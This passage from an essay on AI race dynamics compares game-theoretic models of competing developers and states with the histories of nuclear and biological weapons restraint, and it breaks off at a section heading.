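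If both build, each gets 0.5 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, so the expected payoff is 0.5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 0.5 − 10.5*p*. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | 0.5 − 10.5*p* | 1 − 11*p* |
| You hold back | −10*p* | 0.5 |

If the rival builds, you do better to build too, for any *p* below 100%. The rival has already exposed you to the danger, so holding back would only lose you your chance of winning. If the rival holds back, you do better to hold back too when 0.5 is more than 1 − 11*p*, which is true when *p* is above about 4.5%.

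With a risk of 2%, building alone is worth 0.78, joint restraint 0.5, and joint building 0.29. Whatever the other does, each developer does better by building, although both would prefer joint restraint to joint building. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back gives little assurance, because each side gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own.

With a risk of 10%, joint building is worth −0.55 to each developer, which is worse than losing a race that ends safely. Building alone is worth −0.1, so neither wants to build if the other will hold back. But a developer that holds back while the other builds gets −1. Both building and both holding back are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this kind of game a trust dilemma. Two developers can build something that both consider a terrible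 bet because each expects the other to build it.

How much trust the rivals need depends on the risk. At a risk of 5%, holding back is better only if the rival is more than 90% likely to hold back too. At 10% the threshold is 43%, and at 25% it is 14%. Someone who accepts Amodei's range and these payoffs should therefore want a joint halt and be willing to join one without being certain that the rival will comply.

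The threshold of 4.5% comes from the choice of −10. If a catastrophe counts as −100, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. If it counts as 0, no worse than losing the race, the threshold rises to 50%. A company that thinks only of its shareholders is closer to the last case, because they can lose no more than they invested. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so much of the cost would fall on people who have no part in the decision. (The people who run the company would of course be among the victims of an extinction.)

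### When a second builder adds danger

Restraint may be a better choice than the model suggests, because the model assumes that two builders are no more dangerous than one. Suppose the risk is 10% if one developer builds and 20% if both do. If the rival builds, holding back is worth −1 and building is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.6. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither developer needs to trust the other to hold back.

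With these payoffs and a 10% risk from the first builder, the rival does better to hold back if a second system would push the total risk above about 14%. Two systems that each had an independent 10% chance of failing would bring the total to 19%, and haste could raise it further. But if the danger comes from a problem that is solved either for everyone or for no one, the second builder adds hardly any risk, and the game becomes one of trust again.

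Roussel and colleagues reach a similar range of outcomes in a game between two states. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.) A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

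- If loss of control costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, both racing and both pausing are stable.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

When the states are unequal, the leader may instead pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. Pausing against a racer can make sense in this model because a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of finishing first, and if it does, there is no disaster. This assumption favors pausing, since a state that really stopped could not win.

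### How much care to take

Developers also choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice for *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a number *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* measures enmity: the teams don't care who wins if it is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

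In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* slightly, by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing to another team is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by *ε*. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), which is the equilibrium as long as it is below 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and five teams each choose one fifth. A team with more rivals takes more risk because it is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by lowering its safety level.

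The model has two other versions, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which every team knows every team's. The table gives the probability of disaster calculated from the formulas when *µ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
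| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. Adding teams can lower the risk only when teams know just their own capability and *µ* is large, so that skill matters much more than recklessness. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

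The model's percentages are not forecasts. In the model, every team has to join the race, and no team considers a disaster worse than a hated rival's victory. That would be a strange view for anyone who expects to die in the disaster. Teams that feared disaster more would take more care.

### Whether it helps to see what a rival is doing

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anything about capabilities, including its own. A leader who knows that the second team is close behind will take fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. This seems to count against the inspections that any agreement would depend on.

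Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their game, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. If it is moderate, both can persist. If it is high, restraint is still an equilibrium but racing is not. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

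The two results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too, and fear of that response holds them back, but only if they can see each other's sprints. Frontier developers make decisions repeatedly, so the newer model fits them better on this point. It also shows how large a risk companies might accept if they cared only about profit. Suppose capabilities start level with safety, profits grow by 30% a year while both firms race, and safety advances half as fast as capabilities do at full speed. The firms would then be better off pacing forever than racing forever only if racing carried an effective risk of disaster above about 15% a year.

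### One company slowing down alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three companies during the period between an automated coder and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Gan estimates that if the companies race, this period would last 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same share of computing power for capability research at every company, it would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%.

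The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and then worked out how strongly they must want to win for that to be their best choice. The model can therefore show how far what each company does alone might differ from what would be best for them jointly, but it can't show that companies will race this fast.

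Two forces separate them. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' prospects, but each company considers only its own third of the loss its speed might cause. Arriving first also improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in the risk of catastrophe if it is removed before the other force and less if it is removed after, with an average of 65% over the two orders. The average is 44% if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%.

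If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. This result supports the companies that have called for a joint slowdown instead of stopping alone. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

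### The argument that a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise the case for a national race to superintelligence while accepting its two assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman draw three conclusions from these assumptions, all of which count against racing.

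A race could start a war. If a system could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Secrecy would not help much, because such a project needs huge data centres. If the rival could steal the results, the race would bring no lasting lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage requires extremely fast progress, since otherwise rivals could keep up, and that fast progress makes loss of control most likely. Finally, whoever controlled a system stronger than every foreign army could also overpower their own country's institutions, so an American project meant to protect democracy might end it.

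They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will do the same. Verification could then be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

A prisoner's dilemma remains possible, however. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the arms race as one, on the grounds that defeat by an opponent is an immediate danger and misaligned AI is a later one. Katzke and Futerman say that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval makes both states prefer not to build. But in the two-player game above, each side still does better to build at a 2% risk, which is not negligible. Katzke and Futerman's argument works if the three dangers together are large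 enough, which is plausible but needs an estimate.

Their assumption of a decisive advantage also makes trust harder. If losing the race means being at the mercy of an enemy, it may be about as bad as a catastrophe. Scoring a loss at −10 in the two-player game doesn't change the 4.5% threshold, since nobody loses when both hold back. But at a risk of 10%, each side must now be 89% sure that the other will hold back, up from 43%. The assumption therefore makes stopping alone dangerous as well as racing, and imperfect inspections may not provide enough assurance.

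Katzke and Futerman give an example of this. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build superintelligence. It would change its mind if an agreement brought the 20% chance below 10%, which is much easier than bringing it to zero.

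### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The readiness to attack a rival's project, which Katzke and Futerman count among the dangers, might also keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to cyberattacks and other sabotage. If each great power knows that the others would sabotage any project that threatened to let it dominate them, none has much reason to start one. They say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist and suggesting how to keep it stable, not advocating attacks.

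In the two-player game, a threat of this kind could work even at a risk of 2%, where promises fail. At that risk, building alone is worth 0.78, against 0.5 for joint restraint. Suppose the rival can stop the project half the time. Building is still better than restraint if failure returns the builder to 0.5, because it has lost nothing by trying. Restraint is better if each failure leaves the builder more than 0.28 below 0.5, for instance because the sabotage destroys expensive data centres.

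*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls deterrence promising but raises several objections. Threats of sabotage could escalate into military conflict. Such threats would probably slow the most advanced projects temporarily without permanently stopping AI progress. And if developers protected their systems well against cyberattack, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Better security, which also keeps thieves and terrorists away from dangerous models, could therefore weaken this kind of deterrence.

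A state must also notice a dangerous project in time to stop it. Katzke and Futerman expect large data centres to be easy to see, but they concede that this could change if developers learn to train AI across many sites or with much less computing power.

### What the models take for granted

Most of these models give every player the same correct estimate of the risk. Real developers disagree about it, and that can ruin a joint halt. Suppose one developer in the two-player game puts the risk at 2% and the other at 20%, and each thinks its figure holds whether one or both of them build. The first will build whatever the second does. The second knows this and builds too, even though it regards the project as reckless, because building is the better reply to a rival who builds. If the second believes that its own entry would add a lot of danger, it may stay out, but the first still builds.

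Evidence that persuaded the optimist of the danger, perhaps from an early accident, could therefore do more than a treaty the optimist doesn't believe in. Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs about the danger among their model's omissions.

The models also differ in whom a disaster harms. In the analysis in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), only unsafe development is stable when the risk of disaster is below about 52%, safe and unsafe development can both persist between 52% and 92%, and only safe development is stable above that. The thresholds are this high because a reckless player can lose only its own winnings, and the disaster it causes doesn't affect the careful player. That assumption fits an ordinary business risk better than extinction.

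States and companies are not single agents. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders face a presidential election every four years, which can favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interest. In a company, founders, employees and shareholders may want different things. A chief executive might prefer a joint halt but fear that investors would sell their shares at the first sign of one. Disagreement can also hold a project back, because some of the people it needs may refuse to work on it.

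## The atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are the strongest historical evidence that people will build whatever they can. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms can split. Six and a half years later the United States exploded an atomic bomb, and by the end of 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done the same. The founders of Mechanize use the bomb as their main example of a technology too decisive to stop. Yet many other countries could have built one and never did, and even the United States had several chances to stop.

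### What physicists knew by 1940

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split (fission), releasing energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, causing a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw its military use. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), three other physicists independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week of news of fission spreading in January 1939. Szilard persuaded one of them, Enrico Fermi, not to publish, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published that spring. By the end of April, Germany had a secret nuclear project. This early attempt at restraint needed only a handful of people to agree, and it failed because one group refused.

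Physicists still didn't know whether a bomb was practical. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety a uranium bomb needs, and no chemical process can separate it from the rest. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a chain reaction would take 44 tons of uranium. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, put the figure at "a pound or two". The lower estimate meant that several countries could have built a bomb, rather than none. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

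### Why only the United States finished during the war

Germany, Britain, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States all had nuclear programmes during the war. Japan's grew to about 100 researchers, and the Soviet one had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. By August 1945 the United States had spent $1.83 billion on it, about 0.75% of one year's national income.

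Most of this money went to making the material for the bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* attributes 84% of the spending through the end of 1945 to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, and Hanford made plutonium, an artificial element that can also fuel a bomb. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons, accounted for 4%.

No other country made a comparable commitment, and the United States nearly didn't either. Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a warning letter in 1939, but a poorly run committee with little money then oversaw the work for three years. Britain sent a report showing that a bomb was feasible, and the committee's head filed it without showing it to his scientists. Ord credits Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, with helping to start the real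 effort. Spending over the next three years was more than a hundred times that of the previous three. With another year's delay, the project might have been unfinished when the war ended, and Congress would then have had less reason to pay for it.

Germany had able physicists and an early start. But its scientists wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. More importantly, German officials decided in 1942 that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed. They gave up because of the effort required, not because of moral objections. Their decision shows that a government can decline to pursue even a decisive weapon if it doubts that the weapon will be ready in time.

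### A race against a rival that had dropped out

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as Germany was losing interest. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, quotes a memo from that June in which the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German atomic bombs could fall on the United States in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew.

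The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to having a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this as final while any doubt remained. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was telling members of Congress about the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the advancing troops, reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The capture of German laboratories and scientists in the spring of 1945 removed the remaining doubt.

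Fear of a rival can therefore drive a project for years after the rival has stopped, because it is hard to prove that a secret programme doesn't exist. Better verification would have helped, but it might not have ended the project. In *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, Makhijani (2025) argues that the United States should have given up the bomb in December 1944, but instead sped up its work so that it could use the weapon during the war. By then the country meant to use the bomb on Japan, which had no comparable programme.

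The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. In the memoir excerpted as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He writes that the most common reason other scientists gave for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let somebody else decide how their work would be used.

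The money already spent was another reason to continue. About half of the spending fell in 1944, and two thirds of the total went on construction, so the plants were largely built by the time the evidence about Germany was solid. According to Szilard, the politician James Byrnes argued that Congress would want to know what it had got for its $2 billion. This is a bad reason to use a weapon, but it helps explain why large projects become harder to stop as they near completion.

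By the time scientists organised a protest, they were arguing mainly about how to use the bomb. On 11 June 1945, seven scientists from the project's Chicago laboratory proposed in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that the United States first demonstrate it to the world in a desert or on a barren island. They feared that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and set off an unlimited arms race. The government's Science Panel, four senior physicists including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, considered such ideas and replied that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In July Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender on terms it fully understood, but the petition never reached him. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August killed about 140,000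 people by the end of the year, and the bombing of Nagasaki three days later killed more than half that number.

### The hydrogen bomb

In 1949, American scientists advised against building the hydrogen bomb, which no one yet knew how to make. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisers whether to respond with an all-out effort to build the new weapon, known as the "Super". In a hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb heats heavy forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. Adding more of this cheap fuel makes a bigger explosion, limited only by what a ship or aircraft can carry.

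The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Even so, none of the eight members present favoured making it a high priority. Six wrote that the United States should never produce one. They called it a potential "weapon of genocide" because it could devastate hundreds of square miles and nobody could confine its effects to military targets. They did not think an American hydrogen bomb would deter the Soviets from building their own. They thought the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviets used theirs.

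The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed a worldwide pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge could work without inspectors because a hydrogen bomb needs testing and other countries could probably detect the test. A country that cheated would gain only a limited head start, and the United States would still have its atomic bombs. In terms of the race models, they were arguing that the United States would lose little by trusting its rival.

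Truman rejected the advice in January 1950 and ordered a major programme. Edward Teller, the physicist who pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, had told Fermi in 1945 that if the bomb was possible, people could delay it by some years but not prevent it. The United States tested one in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a device powered partly by fusion in 1953, and its first true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

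The physicist Herbert York later judged the committee's advice basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. But since Washington never proposed the pledge, nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted or kept it. The outcome is still evidence for determinism. A good substitute should make a technology easier to give up, and the committee thought the atomic bomb was a good substitute for the hydrogen bomb. It urged the government to make more atomic bombs in the same report, but Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb anyway.

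### Forecasts of a world full of nuclear powers

In a debate with Richard Nixon in October 1960, John F. Kennedy said there were signs that "10, 15, or 20 nations" would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). The actual number was five. In March 1963, as president, he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Peter Lavoy's *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) traces this warning to a secret study by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who named eight countries that might join the existing four by 1973. Of the eight, China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built a bomb, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not.

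The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (June 1963), a more careful estimate by American intelligence agencies, also identified eight countries with the physical and financial means to build nuclear weapons within a decade. It gave the time each would need for a first test.

| Country | Estimated time to a first test after deciding to build | Outcome |
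|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | No bomb |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Built weapons, never officially acknowledged |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | No bomb |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | No bomb |
| India | 4–5 years | First test in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 years | No bomb |
| Japan | 5–6 years | No bomb |
| China | Possibly as early as 1964 | First test in 1964 |

The analysts correctly expected political and military motives to matter more than wealth or technical skill in determining which countries would build a bomb. Canada was the closest to being able to build one but never tried, while China persisted despite economic trouble and the loss of Soviet help. Cost was not the main obstacle. The analysts thought a minimal programme, making one or two small bombs a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first test, less than a tenth of what the Manhattan Project had cost.

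Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the first five to build them, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts their combined stock at about 12,187 warheads. Four countries followed the United States between 1945 and 1964, or about one every five years. In the 62 years since, only five more have built a bomb, including South Africa, which no longer has any. That is about one every twelve years. The rate fell even though the number of countries with the necessary money and knowledge grew.

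The forecasts may have been too high partly because people acted on them. Kennedy's administration sought a ban on atmospheric tests to make new weapons programmes more expensive and less legitimate. Lavoy attributes the slower spread that followed to the priority President Johnson gave the problem. In January 1965 an official Committee on Nuclear Proliferation told Johnson that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread. If the forecasts described what would happen without intervention, the slower spread does not by itself show that they were wrong.

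### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. In 1966, American analysts thought it would need substantial outside help to make a bomb. It started a crash programme in 1973 and, according to Lavoy, had produced six weapons that aircraft could carry when the government ended the programme in 1989. It then dismantled the bombs and the equipment for making them.

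South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. When President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme two years later, he said the country had disarmed because the end of the fighting in Angola and of the Cold War had made it safer. Some historians suspect that the white government also did not want to leave the bomb to a black-led government. Either way, South Africa's leaders gave up a working weapon when they no longer saw enough use for it. The engineers still knew how to make one, but without the material and the plants they could not have done so quickly.

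### What held the others back

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five that had tested them by then promise to work towards disarmament. Unlike the treaty banning biological weapons, it provides for inspections by an international agency to check that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

The treaty can't be the whole explanation. In 1963, five years before it opened for signature, the CIA had found that six of its eight candidates were keeping to peaceful programmes. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. India made its 1974 device using supposedly peaceful facilities, and American analysts then became more doubtful that inspectors would detect cheating. Still, the analysts of 1963 had predicted that an agreement would restrain even some countries that didn't sign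 it and would strengthen domestic opponents of the bomb. Such a treaty may do more to keep hesitant governments from deciding to build a bomb than to dissuade determined ones.

Many of the countries most able to build a bomb also had an ally with one. The CIA expected West Germany to become more interested in having its own nuclear weapons if it began to doubt that the United States would use them to defend it. Japan and Italy also had American protection, while the Soviet Union prohibited East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia from acquiring nuclear weapons. Egypt asked both the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms, and both refused.

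Other countries decided that a bomb was not worth building. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said that Sweden and Switzerland stopped early because of the expense, and that Argentina and Brazil gave up once the Cold War ended. A country with bomb factories would also become an early target in a nuclear war. By 1985, according to Lavoy, American analysts had concluded that the incentives to build a bomb were weaker than they had once thought, and that the costs had risen while the expected gains had shrunk.

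All these forms of restraint had more time to work because bomb material is hard to make. Separating uranium or producing plutonium takes large plants that spies and satellites can find and that suppliers can refuse to equip. But making the material has become easier. Ord notes that after the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union developed centrifuges that separate uranium about fifty times more efficiently than the wartime methods. In its early stages, a plutonium programme also looks much like a civilian power programme.

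This restraint is not guaranteed to last. The 1965 committee doubted that other countries would abstain indefinitely if the Americans and Soviets kept racing. Most have now abstained for sixty years, including two more decades of that race. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and in May the third Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in a row ended without an agreed final document. SIPRI reports that several European countries want a share in French nuclear protection. For now that is an alternative to building their own weapons, but it suggests that they trust the American guarantee less than they did.

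### Restraint that began after the first bomb

Most of what later kept countries from building the bomb depended on another country already having built it. An ally can offer nuclear protection only if it has nuclear weapons, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what a treaty needed to prevent. Neither the protection nor the treaty existed before 1945, and nobody stopped the Manhattan Project. Nobody stopped the first hydrogen bomb either, although its dangers were clear in advance.

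The lesson for AI therefore depends on whether the world could survive the first dangerous system. If it could, governments might limit the number of later builders, as they did with nuclear weapons. If the first system could escape control and destroy humanity, limiting later builders would not help, and the decisions of 1944 and 1950 are the more relevant precedents.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so building a weapon need not lead to its continued use. But 81 years without use doesn't show that the risk was negligible. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% every year, there would still have been about a 44% chance of no use over the whole period. At 3% a year, there would have been about an 8% chance. The record therefore makes a high yearly risk unlikely, but it is compatible with one large enough to matter over a century. Dangerous AI might also differ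 from nuclear weapons in that it could act without anyone deciding to use it, whereas somebody has to launch a warhead.

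## Biological weapons: banned by treaty, made in secret

Biological weapons spread disease among people, animals or crops. The United States built them during the Second World War and gave them up in 1969 without asking any rival to do the same. A treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it on the day it opened, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

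### Why the United States gave them up

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) renounced lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and limited American research to defence, such as immunisation. His public reason was that the weapons' effects were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable, and might include global epidemics. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

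His advisers also had a more practical reason, which was that the weapons were of little use. In October 1969 National Security Council staff summarised a review of the subject in a top-secret paper, since declassified. They concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Nobody could be sure how far the effects would spread. A country attacked with disease would take time to notice and more time to respond in kind, and the response would probably achieve nothing. In an all-out nuclear war, the weapons would probably be redundant. The staff thought incapacitating weapons might help only against a poorly defended enemy that could not retaliate.

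Every agency supported keeping only defensive research except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services. In the same review, some officials saw a military use for chemical weapons, because a chemical counterattack would force the enemy's troops to fight in masks and protective clothing too. The Defense Secretary's office wanted to keep a stock for retaliation. Nixon kept the chemical weapons and promised only that the United States would not use them first. On the same day, the United States gave up biological weapons, which the government considered useless.

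The National Security Council staff described biological weapons as relatively cheap and thought almost any industrial nation could produce them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that the United States therefore had more to lose than to gain by developing them. It already had nuclear weapons, which few other countries could afford, and its research would show others how to threaten whole populations at a much lower cost. On this view, holding back was in America's interest whatever the Soviet Union did. Rivals in an AI race face a much harder decision, because each may expect a great advantage from going ahead.

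The staff paper also listed serious political drawbacks for every option that kept an offensive programme. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war, though the United States had not ratified it, and many people found the weapons repugnant. This disapproval was part of the case for giving them up even before any treaty banned having them.

### A treaty without inspectors

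When Nixon spoke, only Canada had backed Britain's proposal for a treaty against biological weapons. American support helped it gain more backers. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise to destroy any biological weapons they have, and never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them or help anyone else do so.

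The ban depends on purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that members may hold relevant materials only for a permitted purpose, such as making vaccines, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This wording covers even agents that nobody has discovered yet. But it makes cheating hard to prove, because an inspector who finds a laboratory or a production plant still has to work out what it is for.

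The treaty provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspections on its territory. American officials accepted the lack of inspections partly because they thought a country would gain little by cheating. Fermi and Rabi had reasoned similarly about their hydrogen bomb pledge, but they also expected a test to reveal any cheating. A secret biological programme need not produce any such signal.

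### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it expanded the work after signing the treaty. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head and later moved to the United States, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people in the late 1980s, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. Historians also put the number in the tens of thousands. Alibek's figure is about half the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet programme lasted much longer.

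The Soviet program does not fit the theory that countries give up weapons for which they have a good substitute. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, so biological weapons should have been as redundant for Moscow as they were for Washington. It may have gone ahead partly because it misjudged the United States. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues thought the American renunciation was a trick. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other work. The lack of inspections had hidden Soviet cheating from the Americans and American compliance from the Soviets.

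In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised suspicions in 1980, but the evidence was ambiguous and experts disagreed. Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible for several years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, which ruled out contaminated meat as the cause.

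People who had worked in the wider programme provided proof of it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the organisation's work. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited some of the sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty. He ordered it to stop and acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

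That September Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its sites. The arrangement broke down within a few years in a dispute over access to military laboratories, which outsiders have still not inspected. The US State Department has judged in recent annual arms control reports that Russia and North Korea, both members of the Convention, have offensive programmes, though both countries deny it.

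American intelligence had missed most of this. The 1969 staff paper warned that information on the subject was very limited, but reported that no country was known to consider biological weapons important to its security. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the formal order that followed Nixon's decision, Kissinger told the CIA to keep watching other countries' capabilities. Even so, the West had no firm proof of the Soviet effort until Pasechnik defected, about sixteen years after the effort began to expand.

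### Whether the treaty held anyone back

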